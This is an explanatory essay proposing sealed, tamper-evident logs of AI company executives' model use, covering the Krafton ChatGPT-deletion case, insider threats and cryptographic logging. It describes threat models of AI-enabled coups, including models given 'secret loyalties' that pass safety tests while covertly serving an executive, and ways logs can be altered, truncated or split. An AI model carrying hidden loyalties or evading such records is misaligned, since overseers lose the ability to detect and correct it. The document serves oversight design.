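# Sealed, tamper-evident logs of AI executives' model use, opened only on defined triggers

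## What a sealed log is and why chief executives are the hard case

A sealed log is an encrypted record of what a person asks an AI model and what the model does for them. Nobody, including that person and their employer, can read it until a condition set in advance occurs. It is meant to guard against misuse of frontier models (the most capable AI models of the day) by the senior officers of the companies that build them. Outside parties hold the record so that a chief executive cannot quietly erase it, and the encryption keeps them from monitoring his use of the model.

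A Delaware case illustrates what can happen without a sealed log. In *Fortis Advisors, LLC v. Krafton, Inc* (March 16, 2026), Vice Chancellor Will of the Court of Chancery found that Krafton, a South Korean video game publisher, had wrongly fired the heads of a studio it owned. Krafton had bought the studio, Unknown Worlds, in 2021 for $500 million and promised up to $250 million more, an "earnout", if the studio's revenue passed a threshold. The contract left the two founders and the studio's head, Ted Gill, in operational control, and Krafton could fire them only for cause. By May 2025, Krafton's own finance team was projecting an earnout of $191.8 million in its base case, and Krafton's chief executive, Changhan Kim, did not want to pay it.

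On June 2 Maria Park, Krafton's head of corporate development, warned Kim on Slack, a workplace messaging service, that firing the three for cause would probably not get rid of the earnout and might bring a lawsuit. Kim then turned to ChatGPT. He admitted at trial that he had deleted specific, relevant ChatGPT logs, including that chat. Will records the admission in a short footnote that gives neither a date nor a reason for the deletions.

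The court still knows the gist of one answer, because Kim complained about it to Park in a Slack message that survived. He wrote that the chatbot now "starts to answer" that the earnout would be hard to get out of. He was also questioned about the chat at trial. The court doesn't have his question, the rest of the reply or whatever came before. "Starts" may mean that he liked earlier answers better, but we can't tell from the message alone.

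A second piece of ChatGPT's output did survive. Kim had asked what to do if Krafton and the studio reached no deal, and he passed the resulting "Response Strategy to a 'No-Deal' Scenario" to Richard Yoon, Krafton's head of strategy and operations. The text he shared became a trial exhibit. Will quotes from it at length but does not mention whether the chat behind it survived. The plan included advice to lock down the studio's publishing rights and its access to the code, to repeat in public that quality and fan trust came first, and to "log all communications".

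Will found that Krafton followed most of this over the next month. It posted a message to fans on the studio's websites, took control of the studio's publishing on Steam, the main PC store for its games, and fired all three leaders on July 1. Will ordered Gill's reinstatement and extended the earnout period by 258 days. She left money damages for a later phase.

According to the opinion, Kim had brought in Krafton's Legal Department by the end of May, before the deleted chat, although Gioino (2026), in *A gaming CEO asked ChatGPT how to avoid paying a $250 million*, wrote that he bypassed his own legal team. A chief executive's prompts and his lawyers' advice can easily concern the same problem in the same week, and courts have begun to rule on whether legal privilege covers chats with an AI.

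In Krafton, the court learned about the deleted chat from Kim's own testimony and his habit of passing things on to colleagues. An executive who told nobody would have left much less evidence, so the case doesn't show that existing records are enough, even though the trial produced 1,538 joint exhibits and the studio's side won. Kim could delete chats from his account, but he was only a customer of ChatGPT, whereas the chief executive of a company that builds models is in charge of the people who run them.

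### The parts of a sealed log

Suppose the chief executive of an AI company asks a model to plan the removal of two hostile directors. He is a covered executive, a senior officer whose model use must be logged. The system creates an entry containing the prompt, the output, the model version, the account and the time. If the model acted in other software, such as by sending an email, the entry also includes those actions, which engineers call tool calls.

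Software then encrypts the entry, scrambling the text so that only someone with the right key, in effect a very long secret number, can read it. The software also computes a hash of the encrypted entry, which is a short fingerprint of fixed length. If anyone later changes even one character of the encrypted entry, its fingerprint will be completely different.

The encrypted entry goes to a custodian, an outside party that stores it but cannot read it. Several key holders each have one share of the key, and no single share can decrypt anything. They may combine their shares only after a trigger, a condition defined in advance that permits some part of the log to be opened. A formal board investigation might be one. During the opening, the key holders use their shares to decrypt selected entries, and someone screens those entries before investigators read them.

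A sealed log needs both encryption and hashing, which are easy to confuse because both turn text into gibberish. Encryption keeps people without the key from reading the log, but someone with access to the storage could still doctor or delete it. Hashing makes the log tamper-evident, which means that outsiders can detect a later edit, though they may not be able to prevent it. If the log were only hashed, anyone who obtained it could read it.

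### What the log has to withstand

The obvious threat is deletion, which Kim did by hand. At an AI company, an instruction to clear executives' chats after thirty days would have the same effect and look routine.

Alteration is subtler and arguably worse, since people trust a record that looks complete. Someone with database access could change "how do I remove these directors" to "how might a hostile bidder remove these directors" without changing the time or account. Investigators would then find an innocent explanation that appeared to be in the executive's own words.

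Use that never enters the log is probably the hardest threat to rule out. The executive might borrow an assistant's account, use a rival company's product, or ask an engineer for a research copy of the model that runs outside the normal service. Encryption and hashing don't help, because they protect only what the system recorded, and an entry that was never made leaves no mismatched hash to detect.

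Finally, the wrong people might read the log. A chief executive's prompts would be very valuable to a competitor, a foreign intelligence service or an opponent in a lawsuit. Investigators could open the log for one purpose and keep reading for another, and the chief executive could use it to find out what the other covered executives have been asking.

Keeping copies of the log in several places makes it harder to delete but easier to steal. Encryption reduces this conflict, because a stolen copy is useless without the key. But whoever controls the key then controls access to the log, and losing the key would have the same effect as deleting every copy.

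### Why ordinary logging stops below the top

Ordinarily, a company's systems record what employees do and store the records on company servers, and security staff review them or wait for an automated alert. This works tolerably well for monitoring an engineer, who has no authority over the people reading the log, but those people report to the chief executive through a manager or two.

The Krafton case also contains an example on the other side of the dispute. Late on June 2, 2025, the day of Park's warning to Kim, Gill began exporting company files in case Krafton locked him out. An automated security alert reached Stephanie Ramirez, the operations manager at the studio Gill ran. She asked him about it the next morning, and he told her he was "just backing a few things up". Krafton did not grasp what had happened until a forensic audit after the firings in July. Will declined to treat Ramirez's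 knowledge as Krafton's, describing her as a mid-tier employee of a subsidiary. Will accepted that Gill had acted in good faith to protect the studio, though she called the mass downloads wrong. Whatever his motives, the alert went to someone junior to him, who could only ask him about it.

A chief executive at an AI company can tell the staff who run the log to exempt his account, and he will often have a respectable reason, such as an unannounced merger. He can also read the log himself and learn what the reviewers look for, or have it switched off. He can do all of this by instructing someone whose job depends on him, without breaking in. An employee who refuses may not know whether the request is improper.

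Logging can also be switched off without anyone intending harm. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes how a flag meant for internal use at Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, disabled both the blocking of dangerous requests and the logging of flagged traffic. Roughly 50,000 contractors had that access, and they generated about 133 million exchanges. The raw transcripts still existed, so Anthropic could review them later. The episode isn't evidence about how Anthropic treats its executives, but it shows how much recording can depend on one setting inside the company. A chief executive has authority over the people who control such settings.

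Tom Davidson, who studies how people might use AI to seize power, said on the podcast AXRP that in practice there are not many effective checks and balances on the chief executives of AI companies. He also thinks it quite likely that they will want to increase their own power, at least at the margin. One can dispute that judgement about their incentives and still support a log that the chief executive does not control, because it is reason enough that one of them might someday misuse a model and have the authority to hide it.

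### What the Forethought report recommends

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025), published that April by the research group Forethought, makes the fullest version of this case cited here. It considers how one person or a small group could use AI systems that surpass top human experts to take over a state. One worry is that a chief executive could direct an AI workforce to build "secret loyalties" into the next generation of models, so that they pass their safety tests while covertly serving him. The plan would need no human accomplices, whereas in today's companies it would have to involve employees, any of whom might refuse or report it. If AI systems do the work, the record of what the executive asked them may be the only trace, and no employee like Park would have a Slack message about it.

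The report recommends that AI companies log internal use and review it for signs that someone tried to bypass security or insert a secret loyalty. Reviewers should look for patterns over many sessions, since a single request for lobbying advice or a search for software vulnerabilities may look normal. They should also know each user's role and duties, so they can tell whether a request fits the job. Access to models without guardrails, which will not refuse harmful requests, could be limited to channels that record and monitor use, or could require several people's permission.

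The paper considers insiders the most significant threat, especially senior executives who have, or can demand, special permissions. It says security must hold against "even the most senior insiders". It concedes that a powerful leader could remove many of the safeguards on the way to seizing power, but argues that a safeguard is harder to remove once it is established and well justified and does little harm to productivity.

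Davidson and colleagues leave much of the design open. They want logs and transcripts shared with several trusted actors wherever a company keeps a powerful capability to itself, and their candidates include the board, auditors, government officials and even journalists. But their logging recommendations do not specify who would store an executive's records, who would hold a key, what event would justify reading the records, or how to treat an executive's legal advice. They propose hashing model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, so that people can check whether anyone has tampered with the model. Hashing a log of prompts would extend that proposal. They note that a company might face legal risk if someone subpoenas its logs, but they do not offer a solution.

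Davidson and colleagues want people to review the logs routinely, whereas a sealed log stays unread until a trigger occurs. Routine review is more likely to catch a plan while it is under way, but somebody would be reading the chief executive's confidential business every week. It's hard to see many chief executives agreeing to that or boards insisting on it. Sealing the logs gives up some detection in exchange for a record that chief executives and boards might accept.

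That drawback could be serious. The authors warn that after-the-fact monitoring helps significantly only where the wrongdoer needs many bad responses from a model. A sealed log helps even less, unless software can screen the entries without a person reading them. It won't stop a scheme that needs only one good answer, but it can make an executive expect to explain that answer later to people who can read the full exchange.

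### What laboratories publish about their own use

Anthropic's public documents address internal use, mostly in general terms. Its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of goals, includes preventing dangerous use of the company's models "within Anthropic itself", which on its face covers everyone there, including the chief executive. According to a secondhand account by Blockchain News, the roadmap also includes a goal of keeping comprehensive records of all critical AI development activities and using AI to analyse them for insider threats. If the account is accurate, that is fairly close to what Davidson and colleagues asked for, although records of development work need not include a chief executive's conversations about strategy. Anthropic can also withdraw its goals, and on October 19, 2026 it retired one about upholding the document that sets out Claude's intended values.

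The monitoring section of one of Anthropic's risk reports has headings for informal monitoring during ordinary internal use, automatic offline monitoring of Claude Code (the company's coding tool), monitoring of proposed code changes, and security monitoring. None of those headings mentions executives or a record that the company itself cannot read. OpenAI has an automated monitor for coding agents. These coding monitors are aimed at software work, and an executive who wants advice on outmanoeuvring his board has no reason to use a coding tool.

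Internal monitoring has had gaps even where it was supposed to apply. *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi's commentary on the company's August 2026 report, lists among its topics an instance of unmonitored, unrestricted agents with access to sensitive resources. It also describes a model somewhat more capable than Anthropic's Mythos 5 that the company intends only for internal use. Outsiders will have no experience with such a model, so records of how insiders use it matter more.

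This evidence does not show that any company has adopted a sealed log for its executives. A laboratory could still be recording its leaders' prompts without disclosing it. But outsiders can't rely on an undisclosed log, and if it were held entirely inside the company, the chief executive would still control it.

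## Recording everything: how a log can be shown to be complete

Suppose the chief executive types his request about the two hostile directors into a chat window on his laptop. The chat application adds material he doesn't see, such as standing instructions to the model, and sends everything to a gateway, a program that all requests are supposed to pass through. The gateway checks his account and which models he may use, then forwards the request to a server that holds the model's weights. The server generates an answer one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time and sends it back through the gateway to his screen.

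A model working as an agent can take actions as well as answer, so its reply may be an instruction to search the executive's mail or send a message. Software called a harness carries out the instruction and returns the result to the model as a new request. One sentence from the executive can therefore lead to dozens of requests through the gateway, most of which he never sees.

The company could write the log in the application, at the gateway or on the server. The application can record what the harness did on the executive's laptop. But it runs on his own machine, and nothing guarantees that he will always use it.

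The gateway handles requests from every application and can identify the account that sent each one. It can also hold back an answer until the custodian confirms that the encrypted entry has arrived, though the executive then couldn't use the model during an outage at the custodian. The gateway can't record requests that reach the model by another route. The server can record everything its own copy of the model computes, but the requests it receives may identify only the gateway, not the person.

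At an AI company, the IT department manages the laptop, and engineers run the gateway and the server. They all work for the chief executive, so someone outside the company needs to write at least one of the records. For example, the custodian could operate the part of the gateway that does the logging. There is a similar requirement for AI agents in general in a draft standard that an individual posted with the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards. Under that draft, outsiders should be able to detect omissions and verify the evidence without the operator's cooperation.

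### What an entry has to contain

Each entry should include the full prompt as the model received it, with the hidden instructions and any attached files. It should also record the model version and its settings. According to *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026), frontier companies often internally use models without guardrails, known as "helpful-only" models. An investigator would want to know whether the executive had chosen one. Each entry also needs a correlation identifier, a number that every system handling the request copies into its own records so that people can match the records later.

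Records of actions need more detail. A second draft posted with the IETF lists the minimum audit fields for an agent under a proposed identity standard, including the agent's identifier, the person it acts for, the tool, the action, the authorization decision and the time. But *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao et al., 2026) points out that the standard doesn't require the details that determine what an action does, such as the recipient of an email. A log could therefore record that an agent sent an email without showing whether the attachment went to the company's lawyer or to a rival bidder.

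Requests are harder to attribute when the executive delegates them. The IETF's *Agent Auditing Architecture* (2026) distinguishes the user, the AI agent and the external service that the agent calls. An entry for a chief executive needs all of these, plus the name of any assistant who typed the request for him. If the assistant signs in as her boss, the entry will name the wrong person, and if she signs in as herself, nothing will connect the request to him. Separate logins and a field for the person she is acting for would fix this, but the company would still depend on her to fill in the field honestly.

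### Integrity and completeness

A log has integrity if nobody has altered its entries, and it is complete if it contains everything it should. Signatures and hash chains help to establish integrity, but they do not establish completeness, because a log can pass all its checks even if some model use was never recorded.

Zhao and colleagues describe how an auditor can use an agent's records to judge a claim that every action in some period followed a stated policy. The claim is contradicted if the records establish a single violation. It is supported only if every action complied and there is evidence that the records captured them all. Otherwise it is undecidable, and the auditor names the missing record.

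The paper's worked example uses invented records of a firm whose agent emails documents. Before the agent sends an attachment outside the firm, a person must approve the recipient and the file, and a separate authorization server logs the approval. For one email in March, the records of the agent, the authorization server and the mail gateway all agree, so the email complied. A second email has only a confirmation in the agent's own chat window, and the server's complete log contains no approval. This email is enough to contradict the claim that all of March's emails complied. For a third email, the firm has lost the server's log for the relevant hour. The verdict on that email must be "undecidable", because an approval missing from the records may have existed.

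The next case is much closer to a sealed log. The agent's log is signed and hash-chained, and it passes verification. It lists three emails, but the mail gateway lists four. The agent may have sent the fourth by an unlogged route, the log may have dropped it, or a person may have used the same account. The auditor can't tell which of these happened, even with the signatures.

It has been proved that examining a log alone can't show whether it is complete. Suppose a chief executive holds 640 sessions with the model in March and the company logs them all. Now suppose he holds those 640 and one more, which the company leaves out. The two logs are identical, including their signatures and hash chains, so examining them can't reveal which case occurred. Lodging a checkpoint with an outsider doesn't change this, because the checkpoint covers only the entries that the company submitted. Showing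 that a log is complete therefore requires a record that the company doesn't write and that would have included the missing session.

The proof assumes that the independent record is accurate and that the company cannot alter it. A claim of completeness is harder to support than to refute, because supporting it takes evidence about every session, while one authenticated session missing from the log refutes it.

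### The experiment with 28 false records

*Hearsay*, a 2026 preprint by Dai, Yang and colleagues, is about whether anyone can check the records that agent harnesses keep of themselves. It describes an experiment, cited by Zhao and colleagues, in which a log's own hash chain flagged none of 28 planted falsehoods and an outside log flagged all of them.

They ran aider, a coding assistant, on 14 small programming tasks with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5. They added a hash chain to aider's record of each run, then modified the function that writes the model's replies into that record. In 14 runs, the modified program left out the model's first reply. In another 14, it added a closing paragraph, which the model hadn't written, saying that every test had passed. The hash chain correctly verified on all 28 runs, because the records were already inaccurate when they were written and weren't changed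 afterward.

A proxy, which relayed traffic between aider and the model, kept its own ledger of that traffic. The researchers found the 14 omissions by looking for ledger items missing from aider's record, and the 14 fabrications by looking for passages in the record that were missing from the ledger. Neither comparison flagged anything in 28 untouched aider records.

Dai and colleagues acknowledge that this was an easy test because they knew in advance what was false. The hash chain's failure was also predictable from how hash chains work. In a later, more informative test, the researchers fixed their comparison rules before collecting 84 new runs on three harnesses with a different company's model, then altered copies of 66 of the records. The comparisons caught 64 of the 66 alterations, and the search for fabrications raised no false alarms on the 84 originals.

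The search for omissions also found a fault that nobody had planted. SWE-agent, another coding harness, had failed to record 37 of the model's 412 tool calls, with omissions in 19 of its 28 runs. When it rejected a reply, for example because the reply contained several calls, it saved neither the reply nor the rejection. So a company's log of its chief executive's agents could be incomplete without anyone intending it.

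An investigator who opened a log with a missing reply probably wouldn't notice the gap. Dai and colleagues had one AI model check whether aider's records were faithful. It labeled 7 of the 14 records with a missing reply unfaithful, but also 5 of the 13 honest ones, which is not much better than guessing.

Two limits matter for executives. First, the search for fabrications did not cover prompts, because nobody outside the harness had witnessed what the user asked, and an executive's prompts are the most important part of a sealed log. Second, the outside ledger is only as trustworthy as the people who run it. To address this, Dai and colleagues fetched the model provider's stored copies of all 708 calls from the 84 runs, and every copy matched the ledger exactly. But an AI company's chief executive also controls the provider, so this check would lose most of its value there.

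### Counting sessions against other records

An invented example shows how the comparison might work for an executive. In March the sealed log contains 640 sessions from the chief executive's account. A gateway counter run by the custodian recorded 652. The difference of 12 understates the problem, because the custodian has to match sessions by identifier rather than compare totals:

| Sessions in March | Number |
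|---|---|
| In both the log and the gateway count | 636 |
| In the gateway count only | 16 |
| In the log only | 4 |

The four extra sessions in the log began just before midnight on the last day of February, and the gateway counted them under that month. Of the 16 sessions missing from the log, 11 lost their connection before the model answered. (A stricter design would log those as well, since the prompt had already arrived.) Engineers testing the account produced three more. The remaining two, out of 652, are unexplained, and even so small a gap matters because a person hiding a conversation might need to remove only one session.

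The custodian can do all this without opening the log, because the comparison needs only identifiers, times and hashes of the encrypted entries, not their text. Zhao and colleagues advise that a second record keep only the fields the check requires. This is especially important here because a gateway that kept full copies of the prompts would hold an unsealed duplicate of the sealed log.

The gateway can't count sessions that never reached it. Computing-time records, ideally from an outside firm that runs the data centre, might reveal some of them. Suppose the company's best internal model has its own chips. Based on the length of all the requests staff sent through the gateway, March's work should have taken about 9,100 chip-hours. Documented tests and maintenance bring the total to 9,300. The meters recorded 9,900, which leaves about 600 chip-hours unexplained.

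Servers process many requests together, so an estimate like this is never exact. If it is accurate to within 2 per cent, the margin of error is 186 hours. The 600-hour gap is more than three times that, so somebody should have to explain it.

But computing time reveals little about conversations. At three chip-minutes a session, the chief executive's 640 sessions add up to 32 chip-hours, which is well inside the margin of error. These records therefore won't expose a request for advice about two directors, though they might expose a large hidden project, such as the AI workforce building secret loyalties that Davidson and colleagues worry about.

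### Gaps in coverage

An outsider looking for gaps could first ask what the company claims to log. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) proposes that developers report how they monitor internal access and whether they log all interactions. A company that says it logs all interactions would still need to define what "all" covers.

Rules are the main way to cover model use through an assistant's account. The company can extend the log to named assistants and forbid shared logins, and sign-in technology can tie each account to one person. These measures don't cover a colleague outside the scheme whom the executive asks for help in conversation. The colleague's request to the model would look like ordinary work, and the log would have no record of the conversation.

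The log can cover personal accounts and other companies' models mostly through contracts. An executive can agree to register his accounts and to use outside models for work only through a business account that sends its records to the custodian. The company can enforce some of this on its own devices but not on a private phone, and searching its customers' accounts for one that might be his would seriously intrude on everyone else's privacy.

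Technical measures help most with direct access to model weights. The company can keep the weights on servers that respond only to the gateway, require several people to approve any exception, and notify the custodian of each one. Records of computing time add a rough check. But no log can cover a copy of the weights on hardware that nobody monitors.

So the company shouldn't claim that the log contains everything its chief executive asks of any AI. It could reasonably claim that the log contains every request from his and his named assistants' registered accounts to models on the company's own servers. A custodian could test that narrower claim.

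### Whether the named model wrote the answer

An entry can have every field filled in and still be false. Someone might have replaced a damaging answer before the system encrypted the entry, or recorded the name of the public model when the executive was using a helpful-only one. Tests that send a service new questions, such as those in *One Token Is Enough* (2026), can help identify the model the service is running now, but not the one that produced an answer logged months ago.

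A commitment, which is a fingerprint that fixes data at a given moment without revealing it, can help show that a log is complete. *IMMACULATE* (Guo, Qu and colleagues, 2026) uses commitments to check whether a company selling access to a model is secretly running a cheaper one. The provider first publishes a hash of the model it claims to use. Before choosing each token, a model computes scores called logits for the possible next tokens. The server saves these scores and sends the user a hash of them with the answer.

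If an auditor later challenges the answer, the provider runs the same prompt and sequence of tokens through the model it committed to and measures how far the recomputed scores are from the saved ones. Small differences are normal because chips round numbers differently from run to run. Large differences suggest that a different model produced the answer. The provider also has to prove that it did the calculation correctly, which it can do without handing over the weights. In the experiments, a protected area of a processor performed this step.

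The check detected some kinds of substitution much better than others. When the researchers replaced a large model with a much smaller related model, it detected between 42 and 99 per cent of individual answers, depending on the model and the questions. When they ran the right model at lower numerical precision, it detected only 1.3 to 10.3 per cent. They estimated the false alarm rate at below one in 100,000, extrapolating from a few thousand requests. Saving and hashing the scores slowed the service by 1 per cent or less. Producing a proof took 400 to 900 times as long as producing the original answer, which would be tolerable for a handful of disputed entries.

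In a sealed log, the hash of the scores would go to the custodian with the entry. The company would have to keep the scores themselves, which take up roughly a kilobyte per token, or about two megabytes for a 2,000-token answer. Guo and colleagues let the provider delete the scores after a while if nobody asks for an audit, but in a sealed log they might be needed years later. The scores would need encryption too, since anyone who had them could work out the answer.

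A lighter method is to record the random seed, the number that determines the model's random choices. Someone with a trusted copy of the model can then replay the request and compare the tokens. In *DiFR* (2025), this method distinguished a model running at sharply reduced precision from the genuine one almost perfectly within 300 tokens. Some related methods compare fingerprints of the model's internal calculations. According to *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025), a dishonest provider could write any text it liked and compute matching fingerprints afterwards. The custodian should therefore receive each fingerprint as soon as the model answers.

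Guo and colleagues designed IMMACULATE to catch a provider that cheats on at least a tenth of requests to save money. Even if the check catches only 1 per cent of bad answers, about 3,000 random audits then give a 95 per cent chance of exposing the provider. A chief executive might want to falsify a single log entry, which random audits would probably miss, so investigators would have to test the disputed entry itself. They might also have to detect a helpful-only version of the same model, which could be much harder to tell apart from the original than the smaller models in the experiments were. IMMACULATE also explicitly excludes attacks that raise the provider's computing costs, but a chief executive with one conversation to hide would hardly notice the extra expense.

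## Making changes visible: hash chains, hash trees and write-once storage

Even if the system correctly records the chief executive's question about the two directors, somebody could change the entry an hour or a year later. A fingerprint stored next to the entry wouldn't reveal this, because whoever changes the entry can compute a new fingerprint as well. A hash chain makes the change harder to hide by building each fingerprint partly from the one before it:

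```
h_i = H(h_(i-1) || i || t_i || c_i)
```

Here `c_i` is the encrypted entry, `t_i` is its time, `i` is its number and `h_(i-1)` is the previous entry's fingerprint. The double bars join these items end to end. `H` is the hash function, usually SHA-256, which produces 32-byte fingerprints. Including the number exposes gaps in the sequence, and including the time prevents anyone from redating an entry without changing its fingerprint.

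The first entry in a hash chain has no predecessor, so designers pick a fixed starting value. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) describes a prototype from Brown University that starts from the word "GENESIS".

The formula uses the encrypted entry, so the custodian can check the chain without being able to read the entries. Schneier and Kelsey made the same choice for the same reason in *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*. They published a journal version in 1999 as *Secure Audit Logs to Support Computer Forensics*.

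Take a morning with three entries. The fingerprints below are invented and have four characters, whereas real ones usually appear as 64.

```
h1 = H(0000 || 1 || 09:02 || c1) = 7b1e
h2 = H(7b1e || 2 || 09:05 || c2) = c40a
h3 = H(c40a || 3 || 09:11 || c3) = 19f7
```

The second entry is the question about the directors. Someone replaces `c2` with `x2`, an encrypted version of a harmless question. When the custodian recomputes the second fingerprint, the result is e862, but the log has c40a. The culprit could change the stored fingerprint to e862 too. Entry 2 would then pass, but entry 3 would fail:

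```
H(e862 || 3 || 09:11 || c3) = 5d33, but the log has 19f7
```

The check depends on everyone hashing the same bytes. If software wrote a time as 9:05 in one place and 09:05 in another, the hashes would differ and the check would fail without any tampering. The recorder for AI agents described in *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) avoids this by using a strict binary format that always encodes the same record in the same way.

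### Rewriting the chain, or cutting off its end

If the culprit also changes the third fingerprint to 5d33, the whole chain passes. In a longer log he would have to recompute every later fingerprint, but this is quick. A small software library described in *AuditWeave* (Nakrani, 2026), which keeps chained records of AI-assisted work, checked 100,000 entries in 1.21 seconds. Checking a chain means recomputing it, so forging one shouldn't take much longer.

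He could also delete entry 3, since the first two entries would still form a valid chain. Bindschaedler and colleagues tried edits and deletions at ten positions in a log of 10,000 events. The chain alone caught nine of the ten edits and nine of the ten deletions. It missed changes to the last event because no later fingerprint depended on it.

A checkpoint exposes both tricks. Suppose at 09:15 the company sends an outsider the number of entries and the latest fingerprint, "3, 19f7". The rewritten log ends in 5d33 and the shortened one has only two entries, so neither matches. But the checkpoint can't restore the original text, so the custodian needs copies of the encrypted entries as well as their fingerprints.

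Changes made before the first checkpoint that covers an entry leave no mismatch. If the gateway sends each entry to the custodian before releasing the model's answer, there is almost no time to make such changes.

Bindschaedler and colleagues record their checkpoints on a public blockchain, a ledger that many independent computers maintain together. They measured the computing charges on a test network and used assumed prices to project that a thousand checkpoints would cost $6,885 on the main Ethereum network and $2.30 on a cheaper network built on top of it. At the cheaper rate, a separate checkpoint for each of the chief executive's 640 sessions in March would cost about $1.47 in total.

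But the times of those checkpoints would be public, and a rival could tell from them that he had used the model all weekend. Checkpoints at fixed times would avoid this and make it easy to notice a late one, which an operator may have delayed deliberately. In any case, Bindschaedler and colleagues think a blockchain is worthwhile mainly when the parties haven't agreed on an outsider they trust. A sealed log already has a custodian, so it probably doesn't need a blockchain.

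### Hash trees

To prove that one entry belongs to the log using the chain above, investigators would need every later encrypted entry so that they could recompute the fingerprints up to the checkpoint. This is slow, and it gives a lot of material to people who have no reason to hold it.

A hash tree, or Merkle tree, avoids this by combining fingerprints in pairs. This one has seven entries and follows an example in the technical specification by Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, in *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*:

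```
               root
            /        \
          k            l
        /   \        /   \
       g     h      i     j
      / \   / \    / \    |
     a   b c   d  e   f   |
     |   | |   |  |   |   |
     1   2 3   4  5   6   7
```

Each letter from a to f is the hash of the entry below it, and j is the hash of entry 7. Hashing a and b together gives g, hashing g and h together gives k, and so on up to the root, which serves as the checkpoint.

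An inclusion proof shows that a particular entry is in the tree. An investigator who has entry 4 hashes it to get d. If the custodian gives her c, g and l, she can combine c with d to get h, then g with h to get k, then k with l to get the root. If her root matches the checkpoint, the entry is in the log. She doesn't need to see any other entry, even in encrypted form.

A consistency proof shows that a log has changed only by adding new entries. When this log had four entries, its root was k. An outsider who kept k needs only l to compute the new root, and if the result matches the log's current root, the first four entries haven't changed. Other cases take more hashes. Going from three entries to seven takes c, d, g and l.

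Under the specification, entries and pairs of fingerprints get different prefixes before they are hashed. This prevents someone from passing off part of the tree's structure as an entry.

Each step up the tree roughly halves the number of fingerprints, so an inclusion proof for a log of a million entries needs at most 20 hashes (2 to the power of 20 is 1,048,576). At 32 bytes each, 20 hashes take up 640 bytes. A consistency proof needs at most one more hash. If each of the chief executive's 640 monthly sessions led to 30 logged requests, he would generate about 230,000 entries a year and reach a million in under five years.

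### Certificate Transparency

These trees already do a similar job for website certificates. When a browser connects to a bank, it relies on a certificate from a certification authority, an organisation that vouches that the site belongs to the bank. An authority that makes a mistake or is hacked might give an impostor a certificate in the bank's name.

Under Certificate Transparency, certificate authorities submit their certificates to public logs. A log that accepts a certificate returns a signed timestamp as a receipt, and browsers can refuse certificates that don't have one. A bank can search the logs for certificates issued in its name that it never ordered. Anyone with a timestamp can later demand an inclusion proof, and if the log's operator fails to provide one, that is evidence that it broke its promise to log the certificate. An authority can still issue a bad certificate, but logging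 makes it much easier to find.

A custodian could issue the same kind of receipt for every entry in a sealed log. The executive should get a copy of each receipt, because he may need to prove that somebody removed an entry that would have cleared him.

The bank's role doesn't transfer as well to a sealed log. The bank can recognise a bad certificate because the entries are public, but nobody can read sealed entries. Outsiders can confirm that earlier entries haven't changed, but they can't notice that one looks odd.

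An honest mistake can also force an operator to replace a log. IPng, which runs several Certificate Transparency logs, retired one on September 8, 2025 and started a new one after a software bug put incorrect data into the old log's tree at two of its more than four million entries. A sealed log needs a similar replacement procedure, with outside approval and a link from the new log to the old one, so that nobody can use a claimed bug as an excuse to start again.

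### Two versions of the same log

The operator of a log could keep two versions of it, showing the executive's lawyers one that contains the question about the directors and the board's investigators one that leaves it out. Each version would have its own root and pass every test described so far. Laurie and colleagues acknowledge this weakness in Certificate Transparency and conclude that users have to treat each log as a trusted third party.

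Security researchers call this a split-view attack. A-SIT, an Austrian IT security centre, surveys several defences, including blockchains and "gossip", in which users compare the checkpoints they have received. Another is to appoint witnesses. A witness stores the latest checkpoint it has seen from a log and signs a newer one only if it receives a consistency proof between the two. Investigators then accept only checkpoints that enough witnesses have signed.

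The number of signatures required has to be more than half the number of witnesses. Suppose there are five witnesses and the investigators require three signatures. Two conflicting versions of the log would need six signatures between them, so at least one witness would have to sign both, which an honest witness would refuse to do. If the investigators required only two signatures, one pair of witnesses could sign the first version and another pair the second without any of them acting dishonestly. With M witnesses and N required signatures, two conflicting versions can both get enough signatures only if at least 2N − M witnesses are dishonest. Requiring five signatures out of seven, for example, raises that minimum from one to three.

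This works only if everyone relies on the same list of witnesses. If the lawyers trust one group of witnesses and the investigators trust another, each group of witnesses can honestly sign a different version of the log. A new witness's first signature also proves nothing about the past, since the witness has no earlier checkpoint to compare with the new one.

According to transparency.dev, a project that develops such logs, witnesses don't check what the entries contain. This is an advantage for a sealed log because a witness needs only the log's name, size and root, which reveal roughly how much the executive has used the model but not what they asked.

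Public witness services are still new. IPng's *Certificate Transparency* lists testing and staging witnesses, but the production witness was under construction as of June 2026. The transparency.dev team was also preparing its production witness as of April 2026. An AI company might therefore have to recruit its own witnesses, perhaps its auditor, its insurer and a couple of universities.

Companies could also witness one another's logs. Schneier and Kelsey proposed that machines exchange the latest values of their hash chains, with each machine writing the other's value into its own log. If two rival AI companies did this every day, neither could rewrite last month's log without contradicting the other's records, and the exchange would reveal nothing about either company's prompts.

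### Protecting entries before they leave the company

Checkpoints and witnesses don't protect an entry that is still waiting on the company's machine, for instance because the connection to the custodian has failed. If someone takes over the machine during that time, forward integrity protects the entries written before the takeover. Mihir Bellare and Bennet Yee first defined this property for audit logs.

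In Schneier and Kelsey's scheme, the logging machine starts with a secret key that it shares with a trusted outside machine. For each entry, it uses the current key to compute an authentication code, a fingerprint that only someone with the key can produce. It then hashes the key to get the next one and permanently deletes the old one:

```
A_(j+1) = H(A_j)
```

Suppose an intruder takes over the machine just after it has finished entry 500. He finds the key for entry 501 and can compute all the later ones, so he can forge whatever comes next. To forge a replacement for entry 400, he would need its key, which he could get only by running the hash function backwards, and nobody knows how to do that. He can still delete old entries, but the outside machine knows the first key, so it can compute the whole series and spot the damage.

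The encryption keys come from the same series, so the intruder can't read earlier entries, but the outside machine can read all of them. If the custodian ran that machine, this would defeat the purpose of a sealed log. The log should therefore use this series only for authentication codes and encrypt the entries separately for the key holders.

Another drawback is that anyone who can check an authentication code can also forge one. *Logcrypt* (Holt and Seamons, 2005) addresses this with public-key signatures. One key creates a signature and a different, public key checks it, so someone can verify the log without being able to forge entries.

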